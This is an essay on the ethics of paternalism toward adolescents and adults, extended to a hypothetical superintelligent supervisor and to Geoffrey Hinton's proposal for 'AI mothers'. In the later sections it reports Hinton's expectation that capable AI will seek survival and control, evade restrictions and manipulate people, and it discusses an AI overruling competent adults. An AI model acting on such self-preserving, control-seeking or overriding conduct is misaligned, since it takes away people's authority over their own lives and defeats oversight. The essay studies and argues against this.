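Franklin-Hall starts from two liberal beliefs. Liberals set the standard of competence low when they explain why adults are free and equal, so that nearly everybody meets it. But they aim much higher in education, and hardly anyone thinks a school's work is done once a pupil has minimal prudence. They hope that young people will learn to question the beliefs they grew up with, to persevere, to enjoy difficult books and to argue fairly with opponents.

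Most people meet the low standard of competence long before any school could achieve the higher aims of education. If competence alone entitled people to run their own lives, a competent fifteen-year-old girl would be free to leave school. Her teachers could try to persuade her to stay, but Franklin-Hall points out that people often don't see the value of a subject until they have half learned it. He calls the conflict between the low standard and the higher aims the Dilemma of Liberal Education.

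Someone who bases freedom on competence cannot justify requiring the girl to attend school by saying that it will make her more autonomous later. Feinberg held that nobody may override a mature adult's choice now in order to protect his future liberty, and if the girl meets the adult standard of competence, the same applies to her. Holding only her to a higher standard would need a separate justification, which Franklin-Hall tries to supply.

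### Life authorship and its two conditions

His solution depends on the difference between making particular choices and directing a life. He describes a man who falls for advertisements and spends much of each day satisfying a caffeine habit, but whose career and family life are going well. Most people would say this man runs his own life, although many of his daily choices are not very autonomous. Life authorship is control over larger matters, such as which roles and projects to take up, which values to live by, and whether to live cautiously or take risks.

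People have a right to the opportunity for life authorship, even if they make little use of it. A woman who drifts from job to job has the same right as one with a twenty-year plan. Franklin-Hall mentions the women's movement, which demanded that women have as much power as men over the shape of their lives, however they then used it.

If adults lived under the restrictions that adolescents live under, they would lose much of this control. He thinks adolescents need not lose it, provided that two conditions hold:

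1. Everybody knows that the adolescent will have full authority over her life within a few years, as a matter of course.
2. She has not yet begun a self-directed life that the restrictions would interrupt.

On this view, adolescence is a period of preparation within an autonomous life. Restrictions during adolescence reduce a person's opportunity to direct her life no more than her helplessness as a baby did. Adults may therefore hold an adolescent to a higher standard than they hold one another to.

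The words "as a matter of course" are important because, on this account, the authority to educate someone ends on a set date, however well or badly the education has gone. The girl is free at eighteen if she has the minimal competence that almost all adults have, even if her parents are disappointed in her. Otherwise, ambitious parents could keep control for decades, since they could always find something more to teach.

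Franklin-Hall holds that these restrictions must be likely to benefit the young person, so they cannot apply where she would do better deciding for herself. They must also leave her an adequate range of options as an adult. Parents may therefore stop a sixteen-year-old from imprudently leaving school to play professional tennis, even if the chance never comes again, because many other good lives remain open to her. He thinks it would probably be wrong to force a teenager to carry a pregnancy to term, since this could leave her with too few options. Forcing her to have an abortion would be wrong because people acquire rights of conscience as soon as they can hold convictions, and being made to violate those convictions can damage their self-respect at any age.

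The right of conscience makes Re E difficult for Franklin-Hall. The transfusions violated the boy's deep convictions, but respecting his refusal would probably have deprived him of every later chance to direct his life. Franklin-Hall does not say which should prevail when conscience and survival conflict. His account at least explains why someone might accept transfusing the boy at fifteen and still feel uneasy about it.

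It also justifies some ordinary decisions that the caretaker thesis could not, such as choosing one school over another. Parents do not have to show that the adult their daughter becomes would have chosen the same school, as long as she will have a good range of lives to choose from when she leaves it.

### A sensible sister and her brother

A mother gives her sixteen-year-old daughter a curfew but lets her twenty-two-year-old son come home when he likes, although she admits that the daughter is more mature. An account based on competence implies that she should restrict the son instead. Franklin-Hall defends the mother on the grounds that a curfew would take away the son's control over a life he is already leading, while the daughter loses some late nights during a period set aside for growing up.

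This explains well why the mother doesn't have to prove her daughter less competent than her son. But she still needs some reason to think the curfew will do her daughter good, and she may not have one if the girl is that sensible.

A critic could also object that the daughter's present choices matter, whatever freedom she gets later, and that a year at boarding school may make her miserable. Franklin-Hall can accept this, because he claims only that sending her there does not deny her standing as an equal. He observes that adolescents chafe at restrictions but don't generally find them demeaning when adults apply them sincerely and sensibly. This is probably true of most curfews, but less so of most searches of a teenager's phone.

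The second condition does not hold for every adolescent. A seventeen-year-old with a baby and a job has a life under way, and so perhaps does a boy who has looked after his disabled mother since he was twelve. Franklin-Hall says only that restrictions do not *typically* interrupt such a life. To be consistent, he should let these two make many decisions earlier than their peers.

Most other adolescents have no adult life to interrupt, partly because adults restrict the jobs they can do and the contracts they can sign. Franklin-Hall regards this as a benefit because it gives adolescents some years to explore without having to make lasting decisions, a freedom adults seldom have. He also suggests that Schapiro had the explanation partly backwards, and that adolescents are still searching for themselves because nobody yet expects them to take on the roles that settle who a person is. This is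 plausible, but it means that the people in charge can help bring about the second condition themselves.

### Short lives, long lives and old age

Suppose a competent sixteen-year-old has an incurable illness and will probably die at twenty. If she had to wait until eighteen to run her own life, she would spend half her remaining time waiting. Franklin-Hall would treat her as an adult sooner than her friends because, unlike them, she is not at the beginning of her life. The boy in Re E could not use this argument so easily. He had a good chance of a long life if he accepted transfusions, and his life expectancy was short mainly because he refused them.

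The argument does not justify paternalism toward a dying nine-year-old who cannot yet manage her own affairs. For younger children, Franklin-Hall accepts the usual explanation that they lack the ability to govern themselves, and that explanation doesn't depend on how long they will live. He needs childhood to be temporary only to justify restricting people who already have that ability.

Franklin-Hall also considers a race of Methuselahs, for whom an apprenticeship of one or two hundred years might be appropriate. The biblical Methuselah lived for 969 years, so 200 years would be about 21% of his life, close to the 22.5% of an 80-year life that a person spends as a minor if adulthood begins at 18. Franklin-Hall does not assume that childhood should lengthen in proportion to lifespan, since a longer childhood might not benefit anybody.

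Even so, the example shows a problem with measuring the period of paternalism only as a share of a life. A Methuselah of 150 would have more experience than anyone now living and might have been competent for well over a century, yet he still could not rent a room without permission. The claim that this is preparation becomes less convincing with every decade. A hundred years of obeying other people is a long time whatever comes afterwards, so paternalism should probably be limited in years as well as in proportion to a life.

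Old people raise the opposite problem. A woman of eighty has already had her chance to make a life, so overruling her might seem to harm her less. Franklin-Hall accepts that this may be true of some people, whose late projects matter less to who they are. But others do their best work at that age, or finally begin what they always wanted to do, and he quotes Ronald Dworkin's comparison of the end of life to the final scene of a play. Losing her freedom at eighty does not prepare her for anything either. An even simpler objection comes from the first condition, since nobody can promise to return control to her in time for her to enjoy it.

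### A stage that people leave

Franklin-Hall's first condition resembles Onora O'Neill's point that childhood, unlike oppression, is a stage that people leave. The chapter *Are Children Human?* (2020) questions the view, which it attributes to her, that a child's "main remedy" is to grow up.

O'Neill's view is open to question because a remedy that arrives at eighteen does not help a girl whose father beats her when she is seven, or a child who dies at ten. Some children also need help to become independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that people who deny rights to children may still believe that adults have a duty to see them safely into adulthood. Without that duty, O'Neill's point would offer children very little.

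It is more useful as an answer to the complaint that children and adults are not treated as equals, but even there it is incomplete. If kind and sensible officials ran everybody's life between the ages of fifty and sixty, nobody would have less freedom than anybody else over a whole life, because everyone would go through this stage and leave it. Most people would still find it outrageous that a woman of fifty had to ask an official whether she could keep her shop. Franklin-Hall's second condition explains why, because the officials would be interrupting a life, whereas parents and teachers are usually helping someone to start one.

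Concern for people's wellbeing may not explain why childhood has to end. *Saplings or Caterpillars*, an essay on the value of childhood, considers two possibilities. If the same standards measure children's and adults' wellbeing, children are worse off than adults, and prolonging childhood would presumably harm people. But if the standards differ, the two conditions cannot be compared, and keeping someone a child for longer does not harm her. The essay acknowledges that this second conclusion is counter-intuitive. A person kept as a contented child until she was fifty might be doing very well by the standards for children. She would still have a serious complaint, because others had denied her control over her own life.

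### When the incapacity lasts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes adults with serious mental impairments as "childlike", in the sense that they lack the same qualifications for rights as children do. Franklin-Hall objects to this comparison. If competence were all that mattered, a man of thirty who reasons about as well as an average thirteen-year-old should have the same freedoms as that child. But a thirteen-year-old who isn't allowed to choose where to live will be allowed to in a few years, while the man would never be. He may also have a job at a garden centre, a girlfriend and a flat he likes, and restricting his choices could disrupt that life.

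The permanence of his impairment is therefore a reason to overrule him less. Franklin-Hall thinks others should be very reluctant to overrule him, and that when an adult cannot live without help, they should arrange it so that he directs his own life as far as possible. A support worker might go through the man's bills with him every month, then leave him to decide whether to spend the rest of his money on football tickets.

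Some people cannot direct their lives even with a lot of help. A woman with a severe brain injury may not understand that a pan is hot, and somebody has to stop her touching it, for the rest of her life if necessary. Her case meets neither of Franklin-Hall's conditions, but nobody thinks it is wrong to stop her.

Paternalism based on a person's incapacity may therefore last as long as the incapacity does, subject to the duty Schapiro described to help her develop. If others restrict her even though she can decide for herself, as they do with most adolescents, they are justified only if she is promised full authority over her own decisions later and actually receives it.

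### A supervisor with an end date

A superintelligent supervisor that ruled competent adults permanently would fail the first condition, as would Krook's conservatorship over all of humanity. A promise to return power once humanity had matured would not change this, because most of the people waiting would die first, and their great-grandchildren's freedom would not give them control over their own lives. A promise to release each person when she was ready would also fail, because the supervisor would judge her readiness and could always find something more for her to learn.

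Suppose instead that the supervisor promises to withdraw in exactly five years. Adults make a similar promise to a child, and she has good evidence that they will keep it, because she sees older cousins and neighbours turn eighteen and leave home. The first people to live under a supervisor would have only its promise. If they had good reason to believe it, the first condition might be met.

The second condition would still fail for most of them. A woman of forty who owns a bakery, has two children and is halfway through an evening degree cannot treat the next five years as preparation for her life, because she is in the middle of it. Adults also restricted her once already, when she was fifteen, and justified it by the authority she would have later. The supervisor would now be taking that authority away.

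Some adults also have little under way in their lives, such as a man who leaves prison at forty after serving twenty-two years and has no home, job or partner. Read literally, the second condition would allow a supervisor to take charge of him for a while. But he has a right to the opportunity to make a life even if he has not yet used it, and he has less time left than an eighteen-year-old. The condition must therefore apply only to people at the beginning of their lives, which excludes him.

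| Who is overruled | Is full authority known to be coming within a few years? | Is she at the start of life, with nothing to interrupt? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical sixteen-year-old | Yes | Yes |
| Sixteen-year-old mother with a job | Yes | No |
| Sixteen-year-old expected to die at twenty | Yes, but with little time left to use it | No |
| Adult under a permanent supervisor | No | No |
| Adult under a supervisor that will leave in five years | Yes, if its promise is credible | No |
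| Twenty-year-old whom a supervisor has kept a minor until twenty-five | Yes | Yes |

The last row is the most worrying. Franklin-Hall thinks the age of majority is largely a convention, which a society may set later if its economy requires more education. A supervisor could argue that life had become so complicated that people needed until twenty-five to prepare for it, and later that they needed until forty. Each generation would know in advance when it would come of age, and would have no adult life to interrupt, because the supervisor would have kept its members from taking jobs or renting homes. If the supervisor also cured ageing, it could use the example of the Methuselahs to argue for a much later age.

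Franklin-Hall has several replies. People need enough time as adults to choose projects and fit them together, and especially enough fertile years to start a family. Minors long past puberty will also take on adult responsibilities with or without permission. But better medicine would weaken the point about fertility, and a very attentive supervisor could prevent most accidental pregnancies. His strongest reply is that a delay must benefit the people who undergo it. A supervisor that taught far better than human teachers should be able to prepare people faster, so if it kept asking for more years, people would have reason to doubt that it was preparing them at all.

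### Acting as someone's parent

Schroeder argues that to treat someone paternalistically is to treat her as if one were her parent, and that this is wrong without the right kind of relationship with her. He thinks most philosophers, including Schapiro, focus on the wrong person when they look for something about children that makes paternalism towards them acceptable.

He defines paternalism broadly, as any attempt to change a person's options because one thinks she will otherwise choose badly. A father who offers his child dessert for finishing her vegetables is therefore acting paternalistically, even if she is delighted. The definition is narrow in another respect, since he is inclined to exclude interference meant to replace an excellent choice with the very best one. That exclusion would excuse too much of a superintelligent supervisor's conduct, because much of what it did to adults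 might consist of replacing good choices with perfect ones.

Schroeder's argument begins with the differences among adults. A father may make his son practise his spelling, but a stranger on a bus may not. If the justification lay only in what the boy lacks, it would seem to apply equally to both men. One can add a rule that gives the authority to parents, who then delegate some of it to teachers and coaches. But grandparents sometimes bribe a child to do her homework although her parents have asked them not to, and a swimming coach who has known a girl for years may push her about things unrelated to swimming. Schroeder thinks such people have some authority of their own, because their relationship with the child resembles a parent's.

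Schroeder has in mind relationships that are committed, forward-looking and involve influence, such as a parent's with a child. Parents affect what their children choose and who they become, expect to keep doing so for years, and have committed themselves to it. He agrees with Schapiro that paternalism is objectionable when it interferes with a person's self-government. But parents help to make the self that governs, and they can sometimes act on what will turn out to be the child's real choice before she can see it herself.

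One father's seven-year-old daughter asked him to help her write a book. Left alone, she would probably have forgotten the idea within days. He drew up an outline with her, let her stay up past her bedtime to work on it, and put some pressure on her to find the time. Before long she was pressing him. Her whim had become an ambition, and he thinks his pressure helped her make it her own.

Schroeder admits that parents who do this are taking a risk. Earl Woods introduced his son Tiger to golf before he was two and used coercive methods to keep him practising. If Tiger is now proud of those years, that may be a sign that his father succeeded in shaping him into someone whose practising was truly his own. A thousand other fathers may have tried the same and failed, and so acted against what their children really wanted. Schroeder adds that even a father who succeeds may have wronged his child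 by taking the risk, or by giving him bad values.

The story about the book is convincing, partly because so little was at stake and his daughter could have dropped the project at any time. The claim about golf is much harder to accept because, as with the violinist's gratitude, the training may itself have produced the pride.

The relationship also cannot be the whole justification. An emergency foster carer who takes in a seven-year-old girl for a single weekend has no past or future with her, and can hardly hope to shape her character in that time. The carer may still send the girl to bed, but she may not do the same to a forty-year-old cousin who is staying with her. Something about the child must explain the difference, so Schroeder's account works best as an explanation of why parents may be more paternalistic towards a child than other adults may.

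### Could an AI be in that relationship?

Schroeder says parents lose authority as their influence declines, and that adults are usually safe from paternalism because few people have the kind of relationship with them that parents have with small children. He allows some paternalism between spouses, siblings and very close friends. Franklin-Hall agrees about spouses, provided that each sincerely recognises the other's equal authority. A husband who hides his wife's work phone on the second day of their honeymoon may be doing nothing terrible if she would do the same to him and they can laugh about it.

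The supervisor is a serious problem for this account because it could commit itself to a woman for life, expect to know her for sixty years and influence her more than her parents ever did. Its influence would not fade when she turned eighteen, so on this account its authority would not fade either. Because it could shape her so effectively, it would also win nearly all its bets. Taken on its own, Schroeder's account extends to competent adults more readily than Franklin-Hall's does.

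He discusses the similar case of the state. He says that showing a government may not treat citizens paternalistically would require the further premise that the state is not, or should not be, in such a relationship with each of them. Modern governments mostly are not, because they don't know their citizens well enough. A supervisor would know an adult well enough, so the argument would have to be that nobody should have a parent's role in a competent adult's life. The most likely reason is that she is already entitled to run her own life, but then an account meant to avoid giving adults a special status would rely on one.

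The best repair is to look at how such relationships begin. A child does not agree to have parents, but she needs somebody to bring her up and cannot choose who. An adult can choose, and nobody acquires authority over her just by being devoted to her. If a man moved in next door to a woman he hardly knew and dedicated himself to improving her life, his commitment and long-term plans would give him no authority over her, and she would have good reason to be alarmed. The closeness that allows a little paternalism between spouses depends on both having chosen it and on either being able to leave. Schroeder also describes such relationships as ones in which the parties expect to shape *one another*. A supervisor that shaped everybody and that nobody could change or dismiss would not have this kind of relationship with an adult.

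People could choose a relationship with an AI system that is closer to parenthood. A widower might talk to the same system every evening for ten years and ask it to nag him about his drinking. It would then be acceptable for the system to nag him, as it would be for an old friend. But the system would have to last, and a company that can replace it with a new version next month is in no position to promise that it will.

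### Hinton's AI mothers

In August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed at a conference in Las Vegas that developers should build maternal instincts into AI. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal article *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*.

Hinton's main concern is human survival, as Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. Hinton expects any capable AI agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control. He thinks trying to keep such systems submissive is hopeless, because they will be much cleverer than people and will find ways round every restriction. They might manipulate adults as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. The only case he knows of a less intelligent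 being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so he wants AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby. He admits that he doesn't know how to build it.

Hinton explained the comparison further in an interview that December with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Evolution made mothers unable to bear their babies' crying, and hormones reward mothers for looking after them. He thinks that most mothers would not switch off their maternal instincts if they could, because they know the child would suffer, and that an AI able to rewrite its own code would keep its maternal instincts for the same reason. If one AI mother did turn against people, other AI mothers would have to restrain it.

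Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, told CNN that the proposal was the wrong way to frame the matter and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI. TechCentral.ie reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's argument that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate it. The site also notes that many people regard maternal instinct as something of a myth.

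Thagard's objection shows that machines would not come to care in the way human mothers do, but it leaves open whether they could come to care in some other way. A related and more serious worry is that a simulation of care might stop when the incentives changed. Balogh (2026) has begun to study this worry in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, using a small simulated world in which people become thirsty and ask for water. A neural network can bring them water or earn a reward by working on its own task. Sometimes the water is poisoned and the network has to replace it first.

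The network learns to score each action from 0 to 1 by how much harm to other people it can still be sure of avoiding afterwards. If any actions score at least 0.5, it must choose among those, and its own reward affects only that choice. Raising the reward for its own task therefore cannot make it permissible to leave somebody thirsty. In an experiment that also involved speaking to people, networks with this protection completed 270 speech episodes without a harmful word and caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. Hinton is counting on a network *choosing* to keep the mechanism, but Balogh has no general result about whether it would.

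The experiment also leaves out the problem of paternalism, because the people in it ask for water and nobody refuses anything. A caring system's response to a refusal depends on what its designers count as harm. If they counted only thirst and poisoning, a more capable version might force water on a man who was fasting. The same mechanism would forbid this if they also counted overriding a competent refusal as a harm in itself.

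Li's objection is the most relevant to paternalism, but Hinton could accept much of it. Hinton wants AI to care about people so that it doesn't get rid of them, which doesn't commit him to letting it make their decisions. He blurred this distinction when he said, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," since parents often overrule their children. Even his example of control is ambiguous, because a baby can get its mother out of bed at three in the morning but has no say in whether it is vaccinated.

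Love does not prevent paternalism, and may encourage it. A mother is more likely than a stranger to hide her grown-up son's motorcycle keys, because she cannot bear the thought of his dying. So people might still need rights against an AI that really loved them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a contrary argument about families, that members who love one another have no need to claim rights and might even damage their love by claiming them.

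A mother has no right to hide her grown son's motorcycle keys. She may have loved him for forty years, know him better than anyone and be right about motorcycles. She still cares for him, but her authority over him ended when he grew up. If AI is to be like a mother to competent adults, it should be like the mother of grown-up children. She can worry, call often and offer to pay for a car, but she must return their keys when they ask.
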